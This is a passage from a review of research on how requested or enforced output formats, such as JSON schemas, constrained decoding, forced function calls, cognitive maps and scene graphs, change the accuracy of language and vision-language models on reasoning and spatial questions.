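Lee and colleagues' main clue to the cause is output length. Across roughly 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free-form ones, and the median change was a reduction of 162 tokens. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in free form, the structured answer was wrong least often when the two outputs were about the same length, and more than 40% of the time when the structured output was far shorter or far longer. The pattern was nearly identical with and without enforcement.

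A JSON reasoning field probably reduces accuracy by prompting the model to write a short summary instead of a full derivation, which leaves it less reasoning to use when it answers.

The evidence for this is a correlation, and question difficulty could explain part of it. Hard questions tend to get long free-form solutions, which a format can shorten the most, and their answers are also the most likely to change from one run to the next. Lee and colleagues drew one random sample per question in each condition, so some answers would also have changed between two free-form runs. About 24% of correct free-form answers became wrong when the prompt requested a format. With free-form accuracy at 61.5%, those changes alone would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points. It fell by only about 4, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right.

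### Models and tasks that gain

Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or no accuracy when the prompt requested a format. Lee and colleagues can't tell why, because the developers of these closed models don't disclose enough about their training. But GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell sharply under enforced formats other than JSON. With XML, its maths accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". With one enforced XML prompt, it scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training covered only JSON.

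When scores rose, it was often because the free-form baseline had a weakness. SmolLM3 scored below chance on the science questions, so limiting it to valid answers could raise its score without improving its reasoning. OLMo 3.1 32B guessed quickly, with no working, in 16% of its free-form answers to the logic puzzles, and the required reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron 3 Nano often started filling in a table before it had worked through the clues, and the JSON version made it reason in sequence first.

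Grok and GPT-5.4 nano gained between 4 and 13 points on the same puzzles with most formats, and these gains look more like a real benefit. Lee and colleagues read 100 cases per model in which only the structured answer was right, and found that most of the free-form failures were genuine reasoning errors. The template seems to have helped the models apply the clues more reliably. Neither model gained consistently on the science questions, so the benefit is probably specific to problems with many constraints to track.

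### Long schemas and short token limits

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that a format lowers accuracy only when a model has little capacity to spare. The main test used 100 competition maths problems from the hardest level of their source. One prompt only told the model to think step by step. A second, 1,774 characters long, required JSON that included a restatement of the problem, the role and unit of every known value, likely pitfalls, a check on each step and an alternative method of verification. A third asked for nearly the same content in prose under headings. If the content is matched, any difference in accuracy between the prose and JSON prompts should be due to format alone.

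| Model | Brief step-by-step prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of Haiku's 28-point gap between prose and JSON comes from truncation, so the gap is not strong evidence against the format. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of Haiku's JSON responses were cut off, and 45 of those 49 responses were wrong. Raising the limit to 4,096 brought its JSON score to 81.7%, and raising it to 8,192 brought the score to 84.0%, which is higher than its prose score in the table. The truncation does not show up in the paper's count of zero parsing failures, because the scorer takes the last number in the text when the JSON is incomplete. In an unfinished solution, that number is usually an intermediate result.

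GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence for Fan's argument. None of its JSON responses reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit only raised its score from 34% to 36%. It still scored 19 points lower with JSON than with matched prose. Fan argues that keeping track of brackets, field order and quotation marks competes with the maths for capacity, because both use the same generation process, and that a weaker model can't do both well. The experiment shows the loss but doesn't measure the competition directly.

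The effect on accuracy depends a lot on the size of the schema. Fan tested the same problems with a light schema that had one reasoning field and one answer field, a medium schema with structured steps, and the full schema.

| Model | No format | Light | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

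These figures largely explain why Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's main test but gained about 1 point on maths when Lee and colleagues requested JSON. Lee and colleagues used a two-field schema and allowed 8,192 tokens. With Fan's two-field schema, Haiku did no worse than with no format, and with Fan's long schema at 8,192 tokens it lost only 4.7 points. Difficulty also matters, because harder problems take more tokens to solve and Lee and colleagues' set mixed easier problems with hard ones. But difficulty by itself probably explains little, because Haiku's free-form accuracy was similar on the two sets (92% and 89%).

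It is less clear that format requirements don't hurt strong models. Haiku and Sonnet were equally accurate without a format, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much spare capacity a model has. On the problems both models solved, Fan found that Sonnet needed a median of only 94 tokens, while Haiku needed 665. This explains why Haiku ran out of room and Sonnet rarely did. But when Fan later repeated Sonnet's test with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original run. Its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model, but the long schema itself could have caused it, so the claim that Sonnet loses no accuracy to the format is shaky.

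Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 harder competition problems, where its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON. The difference is seven problems and isn't statistically significant, and neither is a four-point drop on science questions. Pooling the two gives a significant result, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the data. Opus scored 94.7% with JSON when extended thinking was on. These results suggest that JSON may slightly reduce a strong model's accuracy on problems near the limit of its ability, but they don't establish that it does.

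### Forced function calls

The largest loss in Fan's experiments came from a common production interface. GPT-4o-mini answered the same 100 hard problems in four ways.

| Interface | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51% | 436 |
| Long JSON schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

When the software forced a function call, the model wrote only the function's arguments, with no reasoning before them. When the call was optional, the model used it on 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o, given the same choice, wrote out its reasoning and then made the call on 70 problems. It also scored 57%, about the same as its free-form result. A function call can evidently contain a correct answer if the model writes out its reasoning first.

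Shortening a schema can also reduce accuracy. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with a minimal schema that had only an answer field and 58.7% when the schema included one reasoning field.

### A mostly null result

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They had GPT-4o answer eight reasoning tasks in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, always with the same two fields, and varied the persona in the system prompt separately from the format. For each format, they tested whether answers to the same questions changed and combined the results across personas.

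The count of 48 comes from 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats), each of which Yuan and colleagues judged at two significance thresholds, 5% and 10%. They found two significant differences at the 5% threshold. Accuracy on tracking shuffled objects fell from 99.2% to 96.5% with JSON, and accuracy on the last-letter task rose from 94.0% to 97.7% with YAML. Chance would produce about one such result in 24 tests, so this is little evidence that the formats affected GPT-4o's accuracy.

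These results don't show that the effect is zero. On one set of questions about computer operations, accuracy was 25% in plain text and 33% in JSON, and even that gap was too uncertain to count as a real difference. Several of the other tasks were so easy for GPT-4o that a format was unlikely to lower its accuracy much. The results are compatible with Fan's, in which GPT-4o lost no accuracy with a two-field schema and 14 points with the full one.

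### When enforcement does most of the harm

Verma repeated the separation of request and enforcement on 200 school maths problems, with five runs per condition and thinking switched off.

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting the format raised two models' scores and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing the format then lowered all three scores, by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points, though the 4.4 figure is noisier than the others. Verma concludes that the loss of accuracy, or "format tax", comes from the decoder and not from the request, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found.

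The studies conflict partly because they used different models and problems. When asked for JSON, Qwen3-8B, which both studies tested, scored 9.1 points lower on Lee and colleagues' competition problems but 4.2 points higher on Verma's easier ones. Llama 3.1 8B accounts for nearly all of the large effect Verma found, and Lee and colleagues did not test it. One model's 25-point loss is a good reason to test a model before enforcing a schema, but it can't establish that enforcement is the usual cause of lost accuracy.

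Even for closely related models, the effect of enforcement can vary greatly with the implementation. Kurt tested Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Verma's Llama, on the same kind of school maths problems and found a one-point gain for structured output. Kurt recommends giving the model an example that exactly fits the grammar, and checking the match with a program. A good match should leave the software with few tokens to block. This might explain why Kurt's result differs from Verma's, but nobody has tested it by running both set-ups on the same model.

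Ray found that enforcing an answer-only schema on three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, across 15,000 outputs. Part of that loss may come from the missing reasoning field, and the overall figures combine tasks with very different parsing problems. On a task about who holds an object after some swaps, 98.7% of outputs were valid without enforcement, yet enforcing the schema still cut accuracy from 29.0% to 16.5%.

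In Ray's calendar test, the model produced correct entries 91.5% of the time when the prompt requested JSON and 48.0% when software enforced the schema. This drop is harder to attribute to other causes, because the model only had to copy details it was given and its output was always valid, even without enforcement. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also lost 15.3 points on Ray's reasoning tasks. SmolLM2 instead gained from enforcement, because it handled the JSON request badly on its own.

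Training may affect which models benefit. Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but frequently made instruction-tuned models worse at text-generation tasks.

### Why an answer-only grammar can be too weak

These experiments suggest a remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and impose the format afterwards. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, give it a theoretical basis. Suppose a grammar G permits only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no". The model then has to answer within a fixed number of tokens, however large the problem is. It computes each token by passing the input through a fixed number of layers. The researchers prove that, for inputs x of length n,

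$$\mathcal{L}_G(x)=Th_n(x)$$

Here the left side is the model's output under the grammar, and Th is a threshold circuit of constant depth. A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which turns on when enough of its inputs are on. Constant depth means that the number of layers doesn't grow with the size of the problem. (The proof also assumes that the model's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input.) These circuits can solve only a limited class of problems, called TC⁰. Complexity theorists widely believe that this class excludes some ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

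A model that can write intermediate steps escapes this limit. Earlier work had shown that, for any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), there is a transformer with a fixed number of layers that can simulate it by writing one token for each step. Transformers are the type of network behind these language models. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the grammar:

$$G_a \rightarrow R\,G$$

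R stands for any sequence of reasoning steps and G for the original answer format. They prove that for any Turing machine M that halts on its input, some transformer working under such a grammar will write r · M(x), its reasoning followed by the correct output. The grammar still guarantees an answer in format G but no longer limits what the model can compute.

The theorem concerns what some specially constructed transformer can do as problems grow without bound, so it doesn't predict how much accuracy a real model will lose. A schema for the chair, table and lamp permits a finite number of maps, one million, so the theorem's limit applies, but it does no harm there because a shallow circuit can easily compare two distances. The theorem doesn't cover schemas with an open-ended reasoning field, which permit infinitely many outputs, so the losses that Lee and colleagues found with such schemas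 need another explanation.

### Switching the grammar on late

The practical version of the method, also called CRANE, asks the model to put its final expression between double angle brackets. The software enforces the grammar only between these brackets. After the closing brackets, it lets the model generate freely again, because models also use the brackets for intermediate calculations.

Banerjee and colleagues tested nine models on maths problems that use variables instead of numbers, so the answer is a formula. CRANE beat free-form reasoning on all nine, by 2 to 10 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as follows.

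| Method | Accuracy | Valid formulas | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free output, no reasoning | 27% | 89% | 26 |
| Grammar enforced throughout | 29% | 99% | 27 |
| Free-form reasoning | 29% | 82% | 155 |
| CRANE | 38% | 94% | 159 |

Part of the gain comes from repairing formulas that free-form reasoning left invalid. In the first two rows, enforcing the grammar throughout scored within two points of free output without reasoning for eight of the nine models. Blocking tokens therefore did little damage on this task, and enforcement did harm mainly by removing the opportunity to reason.

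On a second task, translating arguments into formal logic, even ordinary enforcement beat free-form reasoning in all three models tested. Between 29% and 46% of the free-form translations were invalid, so the program that checks the formulas couldn't use them. The grammar also allowed comments, which left the models some room to reason under ordinary enforcement. CRANE did better still, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 46.3%, compared with 32.0% for free-form reasoning.

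CRANE needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many providers of closed models don't offer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach that lets the model reason until it produces a trigger token and then switches to constrained decoding, all in a single pass.

### A second pass or a separate thinking phase

A developer who can't control the decoder can still call the model twice, first for a free-form answer and then to convert that answer to the required format. Tam and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same accuracy as free-form output, apart from some conversion errors by Llama 3 8B.

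Lee and colleagues tested this two-pass method on their six open models. Compared with writing the structured answer in one pass, it significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened 2. The average gain was 6.8 points, more than the original loss from the format. On the science questions, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points above its free-form baseline. The second prompt repeats the task, so the model can probably correct or finish its first answer while reformatting it. Some of the gain therefore comes from a second attempt at the problem. The method needs an extra call, takes longer and uses roughly twice as many tokens.

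The second pass can also sharply reduce accuracy. When Qwen3 8B had to convert its logic-puzzle answers into LaTeX, and the prompt contained the grammar but no examples, it scored 36 points below its free-form baseline. With examples and no grammar, it scored 4.5 points above the baseline. In a separate test of open-ended writing, using LaTeX lowered the same model's judged quality by 13.7 points in one pass and 6.1 points in two, so the second pass recovered only about half the loss.

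Models with a thinking mode can reason first and format the answer afterwards in a single call, because the format doesn't apply to the thinking. Turning this mode on raised structured accuracy by 9.2 points on average and significantly improved 43 of the 72 combinations, but it worsened 11. Thinking should help free-form answers too, so a fairer test turns it on for both conditions. In that test, structured accuracy was never more than 4 points below free-form accuracy for any model on any task. The amount of thinking depended mainly on the question and very little on the format, and fewer than about 3% of the sentences in the thinking mentioned formatting.

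Thinking didn't reduce the loss in writing quality, and for GPT-5 nano the loss grew from 4.8 points to 7.9. Combining thinking with a second pass isn't reliably better either. With both, OLMo 3.1 32B fell 9 points below its free-form baseline in maths.

### Delaying the format within one response

Fan also tried a single prompt that told the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then rewrite the solution as JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% with the long schema to 82.0% with this prompt, compared with 89.0% with no format requirement. GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6% with no format requirement. GPT-4o scored 58.3%, higher than its 53.0% with no format requirement.

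Fan treats this as evidence that reasoning and formatting interfere when they happen together. But the delayed prompt also had a much shorter schema, with three main fields instead of a long list of required details. Haiku scored 90.3% with the light schema and no delay, so simplifying the schema may have helped as much as delaying it.

Ray compared several interfaces on four small models. Accuracy was 26.8% with an enforced answer-only schema, 31.5% with JSON requested in the prompt, 36.5% with an enforced schema that included a rationale, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before formatting the answer. The ordering fits the other results, though Ray tested each model on only 20 problems of each type.

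Postponing the format makes sense when it only affects how the answer is presented. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) describes a task on which the structured content itself seems to help. The model had to decide whether a statement about cause and effect follows from given information. When Qwen3.5-27B first wrote a structured summary of the possible causal graph, its accuracy rose from 93.6% to 95.8%, and its F1 score for "yes" answers rose from 77.5 to 86.5. A version that used prose and two passes scored only 67.6, below the baseline. A summary written after the answer could not have helped the model reach it, and the same is true of a map of a room.

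## Maps written before answering spatial questions

In most of the text-only tests, the required format only changed how a model laid out its reasoning. A cognitive map also requires the model to work out where things are, which should help it answer the question that follows. But the effect varies a lot between question types and models. All the experiments below use frozen models, which have had no further training for the task.

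### The first test, on VSI-Bench

The method comes from VSI-Bench, which Yang and colleagues released in December 2024. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions of eight types about 288 videos of real rooms. Yang and colleagues tried maps on one type, relative distance, in which the model chooses which of four objects is closest to a fifth.

The researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a 10×10 map in JSON, including every instance of each object category and preserving the objects' relative positions. For the distance questions, the prompt listed only the categories already named in the question, so it added no information. The model then used its map to answer. In a further condition, the researchers gave it the ground-truth map instead.

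| Map available to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10×10 grid | 20×20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 46% |
| Its own | 56% | 54% |
| Ground truth | 66% | 78% |

The paper presents the rise from 46% to 56% as evidence that maps help a model judge distance. It doesn't give the number of questions in the test, but the appendix suggests there were 50. VSI-Bench has a small subset with 50 questions of each type, and Gemini's ordinary score on its relative-distance questions is exactly 46.0%. Two other models' ordinary scores in the map test also match their scores on this subset. Every figure in the table is an even number, as it would be if each of 50 questions were worth two percentage points.

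The ten-point gain is five questions, from 23 right answers to 28. If the map corrected five answers and spoiled none, the most favourable case, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If it corrected ten and spoiled five, p is about 0.30. The subset may also have been unusually hard for Gemini, which gets 51.3% of the relative-distance questions right on the full benchmark without a map.

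Of the other two models, LLaVA-Video-72B improved from 36% to 42%, a gain of three questions, and LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 40% to 32%, a loss of four. Yang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model draws worse maps. That may be right, but differences this small could be due to chance.

The ground-truth map on the finer grid gives stronger evidence that Gemini could make some use of a good map, since it added 16 right answers, too many to put down to chance. Gemini still got 22% of the questions wrong, perhaps partly because the map leaves out information. The questions ask about the closest points of two objects, while the map gives only their centres. The grid also rounds positions. In a room six metres across, each square of a 10×10 grid is 60 centimetres wide, but the benchmark allows questions in which two candidate distances differ by little more than 15 centimetres. A finer grid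 reduces the rounding, but it didn't help when Gemini made its own maps, whose errors were probably larger than a square anyway.

Yang and colleagues also tried three ways of getting the model to reason in free-form text. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered Gemini's average score by about 4%. Tree-of-thoughts, in which the model drafts several plans, picks one and then chooses among several answers, lowered it by about the same amount. Self-consistency, which takes the majority answer from five reasoned attempts, reduced it by 1.1%. Scores fell most on estimates of room size and object size, by 8% to 21%, but rose on absolute distance and the order in which objects appear. On 500 questions from a general video benchmark, the step-by-step prompt raised Gemini's score from 77.2% to 79.8%.

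The paper concludes that reasoning in language harms spatial answers and that maps help, but its reasoning results are averages over eight question types, while its map result covers only one. A map scaled to fit a 10×10 grid probably would not have helped models estimate a room's size in square metres, a question type that accounted for much of the accuracy lost to step-by-step reasoning.

### Map and reasoning together on MindCube

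MindCube's frozen-model experiment is much larger, with 1,050 questions. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from Alibaba, and varied both its input and the output it had to write. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of questions.

| Model receives | Model writes | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Answer | 37.81% | 397 |
| Images | Free-form reasoning, answer | 40.48% | 425 |
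| Images | Plain map, reasoning, answer | 41.33% | 434 |
| Images | Augmented map, reasoning, answer | 40.57% | 426 |
| Correct augmented map | Answer | 32.00% | 336 |
| Correct augmented map | Free-form reasoning, answer | 41.43% | 435 |

Writing a plain map and then reasoning produced 37 more right answers than answering directly. Reasoning without a map produced 28 more, so the plain map added nine. The augmented map, which includes the cameras, added one. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing a map may encourage the model to form an overall picture of the scene first. A gain of nine questions out of 1,050, or 0.9 points, is too small to support that, because a score near 40% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

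Wang and colleagues left out the condition in which the frozen model writes a map and then answers immediately, because models tended to mix reasoning into the map even when told not to. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of a map without reasoning either.

The overall effect is small, but the changes are larger on particular kinds of question. In "among" questions, the photographs show a central object from different sides, each time with another object behind it. Free-form reasoning produced 216 correct answers to these 600 questions, the plain map 238 and the augmented map 258. The order reversed on "rotation" questions, in which the camera turns on the spot. Free-form reasoning produced 64 correct answers out of 200, the plain map 50 and the augmented map 42. The augmented map's score is 21%, while guessing gets about 36% on rotation questions in the full benchmark. A score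 so far below chance suggests a systematic error, such as confusing left with right, or answers that the scorer couldn't read.

Few of the maps were fully correct. The isomorphic rate is the share of maps in which every pairwise relation between objects matches the ground truth under the best alignment. It was 7.43% for plain maps (78 of 1,050) and 0.10% for augmented maps (1 of 1,050). The model followed both formats well, so the errors were in the maps' content. Augmented maps contain more details, and an error in any one of them can prevent a match. A map can fail this strict test and still be right about the two or three objects in the question, so the low rates don't rule out that the model used its maps.

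### Counting, distance and direction

OSR-Bench, the test on 360° panoramas, shows more clearly that the effect depends on the type of question. It has between 23,000 and 26,000 ordinary questions of each type, so a difference of two points is unlikely to be sampling noise. The table gives scores in percent, first without a map and then with one. Near misses on counting questions earn partial credit.

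| Model | Object counting | Relative distance | Relative direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.5 → 69.6 | 29.4 → 34.2 | 28.5 → 21.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.1 → 74.4 | 42.4 → 41.7 | 10.9 → 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 67.4 → 69.7 | 32.3 → 36.8 | 12.3 → 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.8 → 55.8 | 32.5 → 29.9 | 18.1 → 15.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 61.6 → 68.3 | 39.7 → 36.5 | 8.7 → 5.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 55.3 → 59.8 | 22.6 → 24.5 | 16.9 → 14.4 |
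| DeepSeek-VL2 | 57.9 → 73.4 | 5.5 → 9.1 | 13.1 → 12.9 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 40.5 → 48.7 | 15.9 → 20.0 | 15.9 → 6.8 |

All eight models counted more accurately when they wrote a map first, by 6.5 points on average. On distance questions, five models improved and three got worse. Only Llama improved on direction questions, and the other seven got worse.

The positions in the maps probably contribute little to the counting gains. Janus-Pro-7B gained 8.2 points and LLaVA 4.5, although few of their maps had the right format. Writing a map makes the model list every instance of each object, which is most of what counting requires. The map prompt also names all the categories present in the room, taken from the annotations, and a model without the map prompt doesn't get these names. A fairer baseline would supply the category names without asking for coordinates.

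The baseline may have another flaw. In the paper's appendix, the prompt for direct answers refers to "the predicted objects' center locations", which don't exist in that condition. If the researchers used this wording, it may have lowered some models' baseline accuracy and made the maps look more useful than they are.

*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Ready for Omnidirectional Spatial Reasoning?* attributes the losses on direction to inaccurate maps interfering with what the model can judge from the image. This is plausible, given how inaccurate the maps were, but the direction scores are too low to show much ability that a map could interfere with. Random guessing among the eight possible answers would score 12.5%, and several models score below that with or without a map.

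The paper also combined maps with step-by-step prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These prompts raised the model's counting score by 3.7 points without a map. They raised its direction score by 6.1 points, which the paper attributes to better use of the map. On other types of question, the gains were generally smaller when the model also had a map. The same kind of prompt had lowered the same model's average on VSI-Bench, so we can't generalize from either result to all spatial questions.

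### Supplying a correct map

A map the model writes can fail because it is wrong or because the model uses it badly. Giving the model the ground-truth map removes the first problem.

In the MindCube experiment, a model given a correct map and asked to answer directly scored 32.00%, 61 questions below its score from images alone. The paper lists only the map and the question as inputs in this condition, so the result compares a map with photographs and doesn't show what happens when a model has both. Random guessing gets 32.35% on the full benchmark, so the model got nothing useful from the map when it answered directly. When it could reason first, it got 99 more questions right.

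In *ViSRA*, Mou, He and colleagues (2026) built ground-truth maps on a 10×10 grid for 81 VSI-Bench scenes and gave them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B along with the videos and 779 questions. With the maps added, accuracy fell on six of the eight question types. Some of these drops are unsurprising, since the map doesn't record when objects appear or how large they are, and the scaling removes distances in metres. But accuracy also fell on relative direction, which a person would find easier with a map. Some of the smaller drops could be chance, since there were only about 100 questions per type on average. The paper also shows one question that the newer Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly from the video and incorrectly with the map, though a single example doesn't show how often that happens.

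*Spatial Harness* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) is the broadest comparison. It gave seven models the same 1,050 MindCube questions with and without the correct map. In a third condition, it loaded the map into a physics engine, software that simulates a three-dimensional scene. The model could then write short programs to move or turn a virtual camera, measure distances and render the new view.

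| Model | No map | Correct map as text | Correct map in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.59% | 30.35% | 56.51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.16% | 46.35% | 83.78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.46% | 41.46% | 84.22% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.25% | 44.79% | 82.86% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.67% | 81.27% | 94.10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.70% | 71.81% | 98.25% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 64.06% | 67.46% | 89.68% |

The same correct maps lowered one model's accuracy by 5 points and raised another's by 31. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 72B Qwen2.5-VL gained nothing while the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B gained 19 points. Recent models don't necessarily benefit either, as GPT-5.4-mini shows.

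### Why a correct map can help one model and hurt another

A rough model of the situation helps here. Suppose that a multimodal model relies on the map for a share *w* of the questions and on the images for the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-w)\,a_{\text{images}}+w\,a_{\text{map}}$$

where each *a* is the accuracy the model would reach from that source. Adding the map raises accuracy only if the model does better from the map than from the images. When the map is correct, any shortfall in its accuracy from the map comes from how it uses the map, or from information that the map leaves out. A model that reads coordinates badly but trusts them anyway will lose accuracy. (Real models can also combine the two sources, which this simple version ignores.)

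Using a map takes several steps. Take the correct map from the earlier example, with the chair at [2, 3], the table at [5, 3] and the lamp at [2, 7], and ask: "If I stand at the chair and face the table, is the lamp to my left or my right?" The model has to find the three objects, subtract the chair's coordinates to get the direction it faces, **f** = (3, 0), and the direction of the lamp, **l** = (0, 4), and then compare the two. One way is to compute

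$$f_x l_y - f_y l_x = 3\times 4-0\times 0=12$$

and look at the sign. If the rows count upwards, a positive result means that the lamp is on the left. If they count downwards from the top, as on a screen, the same result means that it is on the right.

The map prompts in VSI-Bench and OSR-Bench don't specify the direction in which row numbers increase. Reading the rows in the wrong direction mirrors the map, which preserves distances but swaps left and right. This may partly explain why OSR-Bench's maps hurt accuracy more on direction questions than on distance questions. Nobody seems to have tested this, although adding a sentence about the axes to the prompt would be easy.

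Small models that must answer immediately have to do all of this without writing anything down. This is consistent with the result on MindCube, where Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 99 more questions correctly when it could reason about the correct map. Some of the newer models' advantage may also come from reasoning before they answer rather than from special skill with coordinates.

Qwen3.5-27B answered 98.25% of the questions correctly when it used the engine, so the maps contained the information it needed, and almost all of its errors when it had the map only as text came from working out what the map implied. To check whether extra attempts could explain the gain, Cao and colleagues let the model review its own answer over several turns, which raised accuracy only from 71.81% to 77.81%. Giving the model the engine's numbers without rendered views raised accuracy to 95.62%.

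Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached only 56.51% with the engine. The software does the geometry, but the model still has to choose the right operation and interpret the result. On another benchmark, Cao and colleagues found that even the 72B version often misread coordinates and didn't act on the engine's feedback.

Mou and colleagues' own system gives similar evidence, using estimated positions instead of correct ones. Separate software detects objects, places them in three dimensions and computes the direction from one to another. With these tools, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on relative direction rose from 39.6% to 71.7%, even though correct maps in text form had lowered its accuracy on the same kind of question.

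### Newer models and newer scores

Newer models score well above those used in the first map tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 48.8% on VSI-Bench's small subset, where people scored 79%. Mou and colleagues report 62.1% on the benchmark for Qwen3-VL-8B, and *SpaceMind++* (2026) reports 73.2% for a model trained on 900,000 spatial examples. On MindCube, *World2Mind* (2026) reports an average of 75.1% for Gemini 3 Pro with no added map, compared with 47.59% for GPT-5 in Wang and colleagues' evaluation. When a model can already answer three-quarters of the questions from the images, a map must be very good to improve its score.

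Much of the work in 2026 therefore uses other software to build the map. *World2Mind* gives frontier models a map made this way and reports that Gemini 3 Pro's average on MindCube rose from 75.1% to 81.6%. GPT-5.2 gained 19.5 points on the rotation questions. These maps also contain errors. *AlloSpatial* (2026), which uses a tool of the same name, warns the model in its instructions that the map may have missing objects, nonexistent objects and drifting coordinates, and tells it to check the map against the images. In the equation above, this warning should lower *w* when the map looks wrong.

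Evidence about prompts alone is more limited. *Map2Thought* (2026) tried its map and reasoning prompts on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Thinking, and shows cases where the plain prompt failed and the map prompt succeeded. It used only a few examples with ten video frames each, so these cases show only that the prompts can work. *Answer Self-Consistency with Margin-Triggered Question Re-Arbitration for the CVPR 2026 VidLLMs Challenge* (2026), an entry in a video question-answering competition, reports that asking the model to construct a spatial map did not consistently improve the validation score. The videos have abrupt cuts and moving cameras, and some questions are about height and depth, all of which a single top-down layout represents poorly. The prompts also asked for an internal map, so the model may never have written one out.

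Cao and colleagues ran the most informative test of a map that a 2026 model draws for itself. They had Qwen3.5-27B produce the MindCube map from the images and the question, loaded that map into the physics engine and let the model answer as before. Accuracy was 41.33%, compared with 52.70% when the model answered from the images without a map, or about 119 fewer correct answers. When specialised vision software helped to build the map, accuracy was 71.14%.

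This test differs somewhat from the usual map prompt because the engine's measurements carry every error in the map into the model's reasoning, while a model that only has the map in its context can ignore it more easily. But the test separates the ability to draw a map from the ability to use one, which ordinary map prompts combine. Qwen3.5-27B can use a correct map well, especially when software does the geometry, but the maps it draws are too poor to rely on. Its own maps were worst on the "among" questions, where it scored 28.83% with them and 98.06% with the correct ones.

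## Scene graphs, staged descriptions and output limits in image questions

A cognitive map records only where things are, but many questions about images depend on something else, such as an object's material or whether a remark is a joke. For these questions, researchers have asked frozen models for scene graphs, for descriptions in fixed stages, or for answers of only a few words. Each request can change the content, length and format of the output, and most experiments change all three at once.

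### A scene graph before the answer

A scene graph lists the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. For the room in the earlier example, it might look like this:

```
{"objects": ["chair", "table", "lamp"],
 "attributes": {"lamp": ["lit"]},
 "relationships": [["table", "right of", "chair"]]}
```

In *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that calls the model twice. The first call provides the image and the question and requests a JSON scene graph of the objects, attributes and relationships relevant to the question, though nothing enforces the JSON format. The second call provides the image, the question and the model's own graph, with an instruction to use both image and graph. For multiple-choice questions, the model then replies with a letter.

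Mitra and colleagues compared the scene-graph method with a plain prompt and with "Let's think step by step". SEED-Bench has general multiple-choice questions about images. Winoground tests whether a model can match two images to two captions that differ mainly in who does what to whom, and its group score counts an example only if every match is right. WHOOPS! has questions about synthetic images that defy common sense. Each cell gives the scores for the plain prompt, step-by-step reasoning and the scene graph, in that order.

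| Model | SEED-Bench | Winoground group | WHOOPS! |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 48.2 / 37.6 / 56.9 | 4.5 / 6.0 / 11.5 | 48.3 / 43.4 / 62.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.2 / 66.7 / 69.7 | 17.3 / 19.8 / 22.3 | 47.3 / 46.6 / 61.2 |
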